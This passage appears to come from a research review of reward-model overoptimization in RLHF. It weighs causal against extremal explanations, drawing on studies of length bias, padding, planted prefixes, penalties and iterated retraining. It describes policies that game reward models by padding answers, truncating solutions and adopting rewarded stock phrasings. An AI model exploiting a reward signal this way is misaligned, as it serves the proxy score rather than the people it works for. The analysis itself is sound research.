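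The method gives only the proxy reward, so it does not settle what happens in any of the four cells. It also treats length as a binary attribute, so one average could combine a reward for lengthening short answers with a penalty for lengthening long ones. Reber and colleagues do calculate separate averages for responses that start with the attribute and those that start without it. Calculating these averages for gold rewards as well would give a rough version of the table's two rows.

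A more recent test found a clearer preference for length. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model make helpful answers significantly longer without changing their content, and then shorten the results. An ordinary 9-billion-parameter reward model had an accuracy of 24.6% on these pairs. If the shorter version counts as the correct choice, as it presumably does, the model scored the longer one higher about three quarters of the time. When a long version was also slightly off topic, the model scored it below the on-topic long version only half the time.

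These results don't necessarily conflict with Reber and colleagues' results, because the reward models are different and a model can score the longer version slightly higher in most pairs. But Lu and colleagues did not measure gold reward either. They treat the long and short versions as equally good because the content is the same, which assumes the answer to the question in the top left cell. If the length case were true, the longer version of an ordinary answer would be better. The assumption is probably right for most padding, but it would be cheap to check with human labellers.

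### What a policy adds when it is paid for length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied how response length changed during training. They used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter policies on three preference datasets: human judgements of answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack), and automatically generated preferences between dialogue responses (RLCD). The average response grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack, and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

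To see how much of the gain in proxy reward came with this growth, they sorted responses by length into bands of 20 tokens and measured the gain within each band. Gains within bands made up 2% of the total on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The WebGPT figure is unreliable because few responses had similar lengths before and after training. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer, it was still only 15%. Most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD therefore came from longer responses. However, the comparison is between different responses rather than edited versions of the same one, so the gain attributed to length includes the effect of whatever the policy wrote in the extra space.

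Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that depends only on length:

reward = 1 − |length/target − 1|.

The target lengths were 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The comparison method was to draw eight responses from the initial policy and keep the longest. Language-model judges then compared the results with ordinary responses from the initial policy. The table gives the win rates and the average lengths in tokens.

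| Data | PPO with the learned reward model | PPO with the length formula | Longest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% (230) | 56% (118) | 48% (141) |
| Stack | 58% (257) | 59% (252) | 57% (249) |
| RLCD | 63% (94) | 64% (98) | 52% (117) |

The length formula did about as well as the learned reward model, although it contains no information about quality. A preference for long responses doesn't fully explain this on WebGPT and RLCD, where the judges liked the longest of eight responses less than the shorter ones from the policy trained on the formula.

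The kind of text the policy added evidently mattered more than the amount. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty led the policy to lengthen its responses with descriptive content rather than repetition, because repetitive text is improbable under the initial policy. Without the penalty, the responses were longer, but the win rate dropped to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

As in the hypothetical padding example, rewarding length can improve responses as long as the policy's easiest way to write more is to add information. The experiment does not fill any of the four cells, because the policy could add padding and information together.

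The team also tried to remove the length signal from the preference data by balancing it so that longer responses won no more often than shorter ones. On WebGPT, the correlation between length and proxy reward dropped from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, which suggests it had learned little besides length. On RLCD, the correlation only dropped from 0.67 to 0.62, so balancing the overall counts evidently doesn't guarantee that a reward model stops favouring long responses.

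### Penalizing length

If a policy goes wrong by exploiting length, penalizing length should help. Rafailov and colleagues tested this on their 2.8-billion-parameter summarization model, using direct preference optimization with and without a length correction. GPT-4 again judged the summaries.

The correction changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, but the win rate still rose and then fell, and the fall may have been worse. At low KL divergence, the corrected model had a lower win rate than the standard one, but a higher win rate after adjusting for length. Some of the lost length may have been useful, or GPT-4 may simply favor longer summaries.

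Rafailov and colleagues conclude that the policy exploits more than length. That reading is reasonable, and it counts against any account that attributes the whole problem to unearned credit for length. It does not count against causal accounts in general, because a policy that can no longer gain from length may instead use a confident tone, or lists like those that became common in the dialogue answers in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. It also does not particularly favour the extremal explanation, because a summary of normal length can be extreme in other ways.

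A length penalty can also fail when length is the only problem. In both invented cases, the proxy reward is x, the answer's length. Subtracting 0.5x leaves 0.5x, which ranks every answer as before, so the gold curve does not change. Subtracting more than x reverses the ranking and selects short answers. A linear penalty can repair a reward model only if the model also rewards something valuable besides length and the penalty is about the right strength.

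Rafailov and colleagues also fitted a straight line to predict each policy's implicit reward from response length, and measured how much of the variation it explained. The implicit reward is the log ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the initial policy's. Length explained more of the variation for smaller models, and more when the policy was kept close to the initial one. The fall occurs at larger distances, where length explained less, which is some evidence against length as the cause. But the implicit reward also varies more when a policy can move further, so length could explain a smaller share of the variation while having a larger effect.

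### Retraining with extra comparisons

Several groups have retrained reward models to ignore spurious features. They start from a causal graph in which some features of a response determine its quality and others only correlate with it. If the graph is right and the training enforces it, the retrained model should be harder to exploit.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) proposed one such method, RRM, which two later groups reproduced as a baseline. In RRM's graph, as Lu and colleagues describe it, the prompt and response together produce a contextual signal, the response alone produces artifacts such as length, and only the signal should affect the reward. RRM adds comparisons in which artifacts don't help identify the right choice, including pairs of responses labelled as ties.

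*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method that assumes true reward depends only on the question and on causal attributes of the answer, such as accuracy and relevance. A language model lists the attributes that matter, then rewrites answers to make them better or worse on one attribute at a time. The resulting pairs train the reward model to respond to those attributes. To train it to ignore other features, Crome also pairs two answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Differences in length or polish should then not affect the reward.

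The table gives each reward model's average accuracy across the four categories of RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two responses. All the reward models were built on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 language model.

| Reproduced by | Ordinary reward model | RRM | Own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues, model that compares pairs | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
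| Srivastava and colleagues, model that scores single responses | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| Lu and colleagues, model that scores single responses | 83.1% | 84.4% | 85.4% |

Srivastava and colleagues also tested Crome on inputs edited with 23 transformations meant to preserve meaning, such as paraphrasing or inserting irrelevant text or code. The version of Crome that compares pairs was more accurate than the baselines on 21 of them. But its accuracy was still 19.8% lower than on unedited inputs, compared with a drop of 21.5% for RRM, so much of its lead existed before the edits. Like Lu and colleagues, they measured only the proxy and assumed that the edits left quality unchanged. Some of the edited texts are also odd enough that failures on them could be due to extrapolation.

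Srivastava and colleagues optimized with best-of-n, using n from 4 to 32 (about 0.6 to 2.5 nats), and had GPT-4 compare the responses that different reward models picked. Against the ordinary reward model's picks, Crome's won 28% of comparisons and lost 14% at n = 4, and won 45% and lost 22% at n = 32. The rest were ties. The researchers take the consistent gains as evidence of robustness to rare spurious features, which tend to appear at large n. But Crome won 67% of the untied comparisons at both values of n. The gap widened because there were fewer ties at n = 32, probably because two reward models choosing from only four responses often pick the same one. Comparing two reward models at the same n also doesn't show whether gold reward fell under either of them as n increased.

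The causal and extremal explanations both predict the gains of RRM and Crome. Both methods train the reward model on kinds of text that ordinary preference data lack. An answer paired with an unrelated question is an extreme case of irrelevance, and a reward model that has never been trained on one may score it unpredictably. Crome's deliberately worsened answers may resemble the responses an over-optimized policy produces.

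Srivastava and colleagues compared versions of Crome with and without the ties, and every version with ties did better. But the ties came with additional texts, so the comparison can't show whether the improvement came from learning to ignore a feature or from seeing more varied data. A cleaner control would use the same texts for both versions and change only whether the labels break the link between the feature and quality.

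### Retraining without extra comparisons

Wider coverage is a less likely explanation when the preference data stay the same. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents CausalRM, which changes the reward model's architecture instead of the data. In its graph, a prompt and response contain causal and non-causal factors, and an ordinary reward model's score wrongly depends on both.

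CausalRM splits the network's internal representation of a response into two parts and uses only the part labelled causal to compute the score. A second scoring layer is trained to predict preferences from the other part, while the rest of the network is trained to prevent this. Other loss terms limit how much information each part carries and require the two together to reconstruct the original representation.

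On mathematics problems like those in its training data, CausalRM picked the better solution 70.1% of the time, compared with 67.9% for an ordinary reward model. After PPO, the policy trained with CausalRM answered 74.0% of the problems correctly, compared with 67.8% for the ordinary reward model and 72.5% for the best alternative. Yang and colleagues tracked this accuracy, a good stand-in for gold reward, throughout training. Accuracy declined somewhat under the other reward models while their scores kept rising, but it did not decline under CausalRM. They plotted accuracy against training progress, not KL divergence, so a policy that changed less would also have looked more stable.

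The worst decline came from a reward model with a single compressed representation. The policy trained against it increasingly cut its solutions short and left out the final answer in the required format. The reward models that Yang and colleagues compared with CausalRM tended to score long solutions lower, even though length does not make a correct solution wrong. Both causal and extremal Goodhart may apply here. The preference for short solutions is spurious among ordinary solutions, and it seems to have led the policy to truncated solutions, where the reward model was much less accurate.

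Another experiment by Yang and colleagues comes closest to filling a cell. They added the words "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred dialogue responses in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. They trained reward models on these data and tested them on pairs where each response had a 30% chance of getting the prefix. People had chosen between the responses before the prefix was added, so their choices give the correct answers, and it is safe to assume that these five words do not change which response is better.

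The ordinary reward model's average accuracy was 11.4 points lower than when it was trained and tested on clean data, while CausalRM's was 1.7 points lower. The prefix was common in training, so unfamiliar text can't explain the ordinary model's errors. They are a causal fault among ordinary responses, which belongs in the top left cell of the table. Because the researchers planted the correlation, the experiment shows only that a reward model can acquire such a fault, not that a naturally trained one has it.

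It is also unclear why CausalRM was resistant to the prefix. If the prefixes were assigned independently, exactly one response had the prefix in 68% of training pairs, and it was the preferred response in 94% of those, so a reward model that ignored the prefix would lose an excellent predictor. CausalRM's objective doesn't identify the prefix as non-causal. It trains the part that feeds the score to predict preferences, and the prefix predicts them well. The limit on information may explain much of the resistance, because the reward model with a single compressed representation lost only 4.0 points. If so, the causal graph describes the designers' intent more than any constraint enforced by training.

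The causal decomposition method of Lu and colleagues also leaves the comparisons unchanged. In its causal graph, the prompt contains an intention, and the response reflects both that intention and artifacts independent of it. They train a decoder to reconstruct a representation of the prompt from the response, on the assumption that padding and flattery carry little information about the question. They then include the reconstruction error in the reward model's loss, which lowers the reward for responses from which the prompt is hard to recover.

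On the edited pairs described earlier, this raised the model's accuracy from 24.6% to 48.0% for length, which is close to indifference, and from 50.0% to 64.2% for staying on topic. On RewardBench, the share of all pairs ranked correctly rose from 83.2% to 86.8%. The only optimization test was best-of-8, at about 1.2 nats. The raw win rate against GPT-4's responses was 41.0% with either reward model, but the length-adjusted win rate rose from 48.3% to 49.9%, and the average response shrank from 1,667 to 1,611 characters.

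Coverage is hard to rule out here because the decoder learned from 20,000 other prompts with four responses each, most of them written by large language models. The decoder could therefore have introduced information about unfamiliar responses. A gain at 1.2 nats also does not show that a later fall would disappear.

### Filling the missing cells

The studies leave most of the yardstick empty.

| Study | What changed | Range | What was measured | Cells filled |
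|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reber and colleagues | Length, sentiment, complexity or helpfulness, by rewriting | Attribute present or absent | Proxy | None |
| Lu and colleagues | Length and topic, by rewriting | Helpful answers made significantly longer | Proxy | None |
| Singhal and colleagues | Length, by training or selection | Averages of 59 to 257 tokens | Proxy and simulated preferences | None, as padding and information changed together |
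| Rafailov and colleagues | Penalty on length | Several KL budgets | GPT-4 win rate | None |
| Srivastava and colleagues | 23 transformations meant to preserve meaning | Benchmark inputs | Proxy | None |
| Yang and colleagues | A planted prefix | Ordinary dialogue responses | Proxy, with preferences already known | Padding an ordinary answer, for an artificial feature |

A direct experiment would vary both the starting length of an answer and the kind of text added to it. Researchers would sample answers of ordinary length and answers as long as those an over-optimized policy writes. They would make two versions of each, one with 50 more words of padding and one with 50 more words of information, and score every version with both the proxy and the gold model. Human labellers should also judge some of the pairs, in case the gold model, like the proxy, scores padding too highly.

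The researchers would then retrain the proxy in two arms, with the same number of new comparisons in each. The extreme arm would add comparisons between very long answers, left as the policy writes them. The decoupled arm would add only comparisons between answers of ordinary length, edited so that padding and information vary independently, and the gold model would choose the better answer in each pair.

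The invented example gives definite predictions under two assumptions. In the extreme arm, the reward model still has only length as input but learns perfectly how average quality varies with length. In the decoupled arm, it learns separate linear weights for padding and information.

| True fault | Added comparisons | Best-of-n gold curve afterwards | Edits the proxy still gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
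| Length (extremal) | Extreme | No longer falls | None |
| Length (extremal) | Decoupled | Still falls | Both edits to 350-word answers |
| Padding (causal) | Extreme | No longer falls | Padding at 200 words, information at 350 words |
| Padding (causal) | Decoupled | No longer falls | None |

The extreme arm removes the fall in the best-of-n curve under either explanation, so only the edits would show whether the reward model had learned to penalize useful information in long answers. The decoupled arm is more informative because its curve depends on which explanation is correct. If the fall disappears after training only on ordinary-length answers, unfamiliar length was probably not the cause.

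Real results would be less clear-cut, and the researchers should expect partial repairs. Very long answers differ in how padded they are, so a reward model that reads the text could also learn about padding from the extreme arm. A flexible model might also learn some of the bend in the length case from ordinary answers. The researchers would need to report how much padding varies at each length. They would also need a third arm with the same number of ordinary, unedited comparisons, because more data of any kind can help.

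### Edits that change too much

No edit changes only length, so it would be sensible to test several kinds of padding and report the results for each separately. A repeated sentence may irritate readers more than a wordy one. If repetition and wordiness affect gold reward differently, "padding" is too broad a name for the feature.

The rewriter also makes unintended changes, and double rewriting removes their effect only if they affect the gold score as simply as they affect the proxy score. A control edit would help, in which the same rewriter rewords the answer without changing its length or content, but this is difficult to do. Srivastava and colleagues warn that a paraphrase can inadvertently change an answer's causal content, which is one reason they prefer to swap the question and keep the answers unchanged. The new answers in both retraining arms should also go through the same rewriter,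 or the decoupled arm will differ from the extreme arm in style as well as content.

Instead of editing responses, researchers could give the policy randomly chosen instructions about form. Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes randomly assigned templates that fix a response's format independently of its content. He presents them as a way to isolate the effect of quality, but templates that change only the format would measure the effect of format. Random instructions would produce more natural text than editing does, but a policy told to write more will usually add some information along with the padding, as Singhal and colleagues' policy did.

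Unnatural text is most likely in the bottom right cell, where the researcher adds information to an answer that is already very long. If the answer already contains everything the policy would include, the new facts must come from another source, and the policy might almost never write the resulting text. If gold reward then rises while proxy reward falls, the cause may be the unfamiliar text rather than the length. The researcher could reduce this risk by choosing questions with many correct points, only some of which appear in the policy's answer, and adding a point that the policy makes in other samples.

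## Changing the policy or the optimizer

Researchers can also keep the reward model fixed and change the policy or its optimizer. If length itself makes long answers worse, two policies that write equally long answers should lose the same amount of gold reward. If the content matters, a policy that pads its answers should lose more gold reward than one that adds information, even when their proxy rewards are equal.

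In the worked example, the proxy reward is an answer's length, and gold reward depends either on length alone (the length case) or on information minus padding (the padding case). Suppose three policies each raise the average length from 200 to 300 words without changing how much length varies between answers.

| How the policy reaches 300 words | Gain in proxy reward | Gain in gold reward, length case | Gain in gold reward, padding case |
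|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the initial policy's longer answers | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Adds 100 words of padding to every answer | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| Adds 100 words of information to every answer | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The three policies do equally well in the length case and very differently in the padding case. Results from real policies are harder to interpret. In the length case, a policy whose answers vary more in length gets a lower gold reward at the same average length, and doubling the variance lowers it by 0.25. A lower gold reward at equal proxy reward also shows only that the policies differ in something the reward model misses. If one policy makes more factual errors and the reward model can't spot them, its gold reward will be lower in either case. Researchers therefore have to measure the answers themselves as well as their scores.

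### Reinforcement learning against best-of-n

Gao and colleagues compared PPO with best-of-n on the same task and found that PPO needs far more KL divergence from the initial policy, both to raise gold reward and to lower it through overoptimization. Without a KL penalty, PPO's KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, and some of that growth is unrelated to reward. For example, a policy that starts writing "do not" instead of "don't" moves away from the initial policy without getting better or worse. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL to compare the amount of optimization across methods.

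PPO and best-of-n look much more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward. PPO's gold reward is lower at first but peaks higher than best-of-n's.

Either explanation can account for this mixed pattern. In the length case, PPO's answers might vary more in length early in training and less later, once the policy has settled into a narrow style. In the padding case, PPO might begin by padding its answers and later learn to add information. With suitable invented numbers, the two histories give the same gold rewards. These examples use exponential tilting in place of best-of-n.

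| Average length | Gain in gold reward, selection (both cases) | Gain in gold reward, PPO, length case | Gain in gold reward, PPO, padding case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 words | 0.75 | 0.5 (variance of length doubles) | 0.5 (12.5 of the 50 extra words are padding) |
| 300 words | 1.0 | 1.2 (variance falls to a fifth) | 1.2 (20 of the 100 extra words are padding) |

Gao and colleagues compare average rewards, which can't show which history is right. We could tell from a record of response length and padding at each stage.

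The similarity does make it less likely that PPO learned to pad every answer while best-of-n picked naturally long ones. In that case, PPO's gold reward should have been far lower at the same proxy reward, as in the second row of the first table, but it was not over the range that Gao and colleagues plotted. PPO may still have added padding that the gold model likes.

### Policy size and the KL penalty

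Gao and colleagues also optimized two initial policies, with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, against proxies of the same size. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization. They had expected it to overoptimize sooner, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both policies, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same too.

In the length case, the gaps should be equal as long as the two policies write answers of similar length. In the padding case, the gap is twice the amount of padding added. A larger policy can presumably produce more material before it starts padding, so it should pad less and have a smaller gap. The result therefore slightly favours the length case, but the evidence is weak because there were only two policies. Both also learned from the same human demonstrations, so they may well pad in the same way.

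In the experiments with a KL penalty, gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, whatever the penalty's strength. The penalty made gold reward level off earlier, much as stopping the training early would have done. This dependence on distance fits both the extremal and the causal explanation. The causal explanation doesn't predict a different result because a penalty on distance gives the policy no information about which features are spurious.

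The penalty also raised the policies' proxy reward at a given KL, with no measurable improvement in gold reward. This could happen if a policy exploited a feature that raises the reward model's score but doesn't affect the gold model's. In the length case, by contrast, extra length should have raised gold reward before the peak and lowered it afterwards. The penalty result is arguably the best hint of a causal fault in Gao and colleagues' data, but they warn that it could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. It could also come from an extremal fault, since a few wildly overrated responses could raise the average proxy reward while leaving average gold reward almost unchanged.

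### The dog and the barometer

In Ashton's example, a dog wants to go for a walk. It prefers to wear a coat in the rain and no coat in the sun. Air pressure determines the coming weather, and a barometer in the house shows the pressure correctly 90% of the time. The dog can wait for a better reading or press a button that sets the barometer to "high". With Ashton's settings, sunshine follows a genuine high reading 82% of the time but a press of the button only 50% of the time.

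Ashton trained two standard algorithms on this problem, ten times each. When the pressure was hidden, the off-policy algorithm learned in every run to press the button and go out without a coat, for an average reward of 2.05. The on-policy algorithm learned in every run to wait for a genuine high reading, and averaged 4.15. When the off-policy algorithm could see the pressure, it found the best strategy every time.

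Ashton's hypothesis, which he did not test, is that the off-policy algorithm mixes genuine readings with faked ones because it learns from a store of past experiences that does not record whether the dog had just pressed the button.

This is a causal failure with no extremal element, since the barometer has only two readings and neither is out of range. A reward model can fail in the same way when developers train it on one policy's responses and use it on another's. Length corresponds to the barometer, informativeness to the pressure and padding to the button. If the initial policy rarely pads, longer answers in the training comparisons are nearly always more informative, and the reward model learns to reward length. Developers then use it to score a policy that has started padding.

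The analogy fails in two places. Ashton's on-policy algorithm avoided the mistake because it was trained on the actual weather after each press, but PPO never receives the gold reward. The dog also couldn't observe the air pressure, whereas a reward model may be able to detect informativeness from the text, which would make it less likely to reward length.

### Using a reward model on an unfamiliar policy

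Reward models sometimes fail when used to train a new policy. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied simple control tasks, where researchers often train the reward function and the policy together. Some of the resulting reward functions worked for the policy trained with them but could not train a new policy from scratch. The severity of the problem depended on the reward model's design and on which behaviour its training data contained.

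*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) repeats this test with reward functions that human feedback had corrected. New policies with different random seeds did nearly as well as possible in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But in glucose monitoring, performance got worse when the new policy trained for many more steps than the researchers had used while repairing the reward function. More training could have taken the policy into unfamiliar states or let it discover an action that raises the measured reward without helping the patient.

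With language models, the choice of optimizer affects how much a mismatch between the reward model and the policy matters. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compares reward models that match the policy with others that are "off policy" or were trained on prompts from a different distribution. The mismatched ones did well on the benchmark and under best-of-n but did worse than the matched ones under PPO. Among four matched reward models, benchmark scores ranged from 60.0 to 68.7, while results after PPO ranged only from 59.5 to 60.4. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) finds that a reward model's accuracy predicts best-of-n results better than PPO results, and attributes this to best-of-n being more local and stable.

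Both explanations predict that PPO will be the harder test, because it moves further from the initial policy and can also change how the policy produces a feature. To separate these effects, researchers would need to compare PPO and best-of-n responses of the same length, which none of these comparisons does.

A more informative comparison is to keep the reward model, change the training procedure and see which behaviours the policy exploits. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter policy to reply to counselling patients, using a reward model learned from clinical psychologists' preferences. In one set-up the policy wrote a single reply to an existing conversation, and in the other it wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient. In both, the proxy reward kept rising while the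 score on an outside benchmark rose and then fell.

In companion runs, a language model searched the replies for undesirable behaviours that the reward model seemed to encourage, and a judge penalized those behaviours. The search found some of the same behaviours in both set-ups, such as asking several questions at once and ending with a choice between options. This fits the causal explanation, which predicts that if a reward model rewards a feature more than it deserves, any policy that can produce the feature should be pushed towards it. But both policies started from the same model and the same kind of conversation, so the shared behaviours may partly reflect habits the policy already had.

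### Gao and colleagues' prediction for repeated retraining

If a reward model fails because the policy has changed, the natural remedy is to collect new comparisons from the current policy and train the reward model again. Gao and colleagues estimate how much this should help. They divide a total distance d into k rounds of length d/k, with a new reward model in each. Adding up k copies of their reinforcement learning formula gives

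R(d) = k · (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Using k rounds therefore adds βd log k compared with using a single reward model. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add up across rounds. Gao and colleagues expect it to fail when k is large, because the formula breaks down at very short distances.

Retraining may not reliably distinguish extremal from causal Goodhart. Gao and colleagues attribute the loss due to β mainly to extremal Goodhart and expect causal Goodhart to appear in α. In the formula, retraining removes some of the loss due to β and leaves α unchanged, but they assumed that α would stay constant. New comparisons might train the reward model to ignore a spurious feature, which could change α. A causal fault can also appear entirely in β, as the padding case shows.

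These assumptions also imply that each round repeats the first, so the highest gold reward after k rounds would, implausibly, be k times the highest after one round, reached at k times the distance.

### Four rounds of new comparisons

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the experiment whose result Gao and colleagues had only calculated. They used a policy with 410 million parameters, proxies with 70 million or 160 million, and a gold model with 7 billion. In each of four rounds, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions and the gold model labelled the pairs of answers. They then trained a new proxy and optimized a policy against it for 6,000 PPO steps.

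The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed from round to round. In the first round, gold reward collapsed beyond about 200 nats and became negative. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at large distances. The improvements shrank after about three rounds, which contradicts the assumption that α and β are constant. Some overoptimization remained in every version.

The improvement depends on the source of the comparisons as well as their number. The best results came from training each proxy on all the comparisons collected so far, which gave later proxies more data. Wolf and colleagues also trained proxies on the latest comparisons alone, which keeps the amount of data constant. These proxies did worse than those trained on everything, but still much better than the first round's.

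Most versions restarted the policy from its original state in each round. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy, which is closer to what Gao and colleagues' formula describes, the policy overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered. Its average gold reward did not exceed zero in the last two rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's responses, which leaves few distinct responses for later training to select from. This experiment isn't a fair test of the formula, because the formula assumes short rounds that end well before the policy overoptimizes.

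### Why fresh samples help under both explanations

In the worked example, suppose selection has brought the policy's average answer to 350 words, and developers use comparisons of the new answers to retrain a reward model that scores only length. The best straight line through those answers now falls by 0.5 for every 50 extra words. The slope is the same in the length case and the padding case, so in both cases the retrained model pushes the policy back toward shorter answers.

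Retraining on fresh samples can help in both cases, but for different reasons. In the length case, the new answers cover a range where extra length does harm. In the padding case, they come from a policy whose extra words are increasingly padding, so length no longer indicates information as reliably. If the reward model can detect padding as well as length, it can learn to penalize padding directly. Fresh samples both extend the range of lengths and reflect the changed policy, so an improvement after retraining could be due to either.

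In the same example, a reward model trained only on answers of around 350 words would also penalize length at 200 words, where longer answers are usually better, so developers should keep the old comparisons. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, however, proxies trained only on the latest policy's responses still guided a policy that restarted from the beginning, so real reward models evidently learn more than a local preference about length.

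Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried to get the benefit of retraining without new text. They retrained the reward model on the original comparisons, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy was more likely to write. For summaries from a 1-billion-parameter policy, the win rate against reference summaries, judged by a gold model, rose from 62.9% with ordinary PPO to 73.6% after three stages.

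If reweighting caused this improvement, the original comparisons already contained the necessary information, and no new coverage was needed. But the weights were almost equal. To keep them stable, Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001, so a pair that had become a million times as likely counted at most 1.4% more. They had also changed the KL penalty to measure distance from the previous stage's policy instead of the initial one. In a single-seed comparison, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5% with the original reward model. Adding the reweighted model raised it to 68.6% after two stages and 71.7% after three. Most of the gain therefore came from letting the policy move further, which counts against the view that distance from the training data is the main danger.

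*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) also reports better policies when the reward model continually adapts to the current policy's responses during PPO. This result again fits both extremal and causal Goodhart.

### Retraining that fails

Fresh samples do not always help. In *CoRe*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) optimized a video generator against a fixed reward model. After 1,000 steps, the average reward had risen from 0.64 to 0.74, while a measure of movement in the videos had fallen from 68 to 28. By then, the reward model scored generated videos above real ones. Su and colleagues diagnose an extremal failure, in which the generator leaves the range of the reward model's training data within a few hundred steps.

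The measurements also fit causal Goodhart. As movement disappeared from the videos, their subjects became slightly more consistent. If a reward model gives steadier videos higher scores because good videos tend to be steady, training a generator on those scores would push it toward nearly still videos.

Su and colleagues then retrained the reward model continually on the generator's current output. This alone only postponed the collapse. In one run, the movement score fell from 84 after 350 steps to 17 after 450. The generator did better when they also tied it to real videos and had it aim for the score of a matching real video instead of ever higher scores. Making the reward model familiar with the latest samples was evidently not enough to prevent collapse. The new training signal was also limited, because it taught the reward model to rank generated videos below good real ones but included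 no new human judgements about which generated videos were better.

Baldo and colleagues' retraining experiment targeted a list of behaviours that they already knew their policy had exploited. For example, the share of replies beginning with "Okay" had grown from almost none to about 60%. They built about 15,000 new pairs from the policy's own replies. Each pair contained a high-scoring reply with none of the listed behaviours and a reply with at least one. They added these pairs to the roughly 30,000 original comparisons and trained a new reward model, which was about as accurate as the old one on the test set (78.6% compared with 78.5%).

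A policy trained against the new reward model showed the same rise and fall on the benchmark, mostly through different behaviours. This counts against the idea that one or two spurious features cause the whole problem. The result would be expected if the reward model credits many such features and the policy moves to the next when one stops raising the reward, or if the reward model is unreliable on any policy outputs that the data do not cover.

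The way Baldo and colleagues chose the pairs may have contributed. The preferred replies had to be among those the old reward model scored highest, so any fault not on the list could carry over to the new model and perhaps become stronger. Fresh human judgements of the same replies would have been a better test of retraining.

### Dividing the fresh samples by length

Researchers could separate the two effects of fresh samples by retraining only on the samples of ordinary length. An optimized policy still writes some of these, and if it has learned to pad, they will contain more padding than the initial policy's answers of the same length. Comparisons among them would break the old link between length and information without covering extreme lengths, much like the decoupled retraining arm but without any editing.

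As with that arm, if gold reward stopped falling, that would suggest that unfamiliar length was not the cause. Late in training, a policy may write too few short answers for this test. Researchers could then use samples from earlier in the run.
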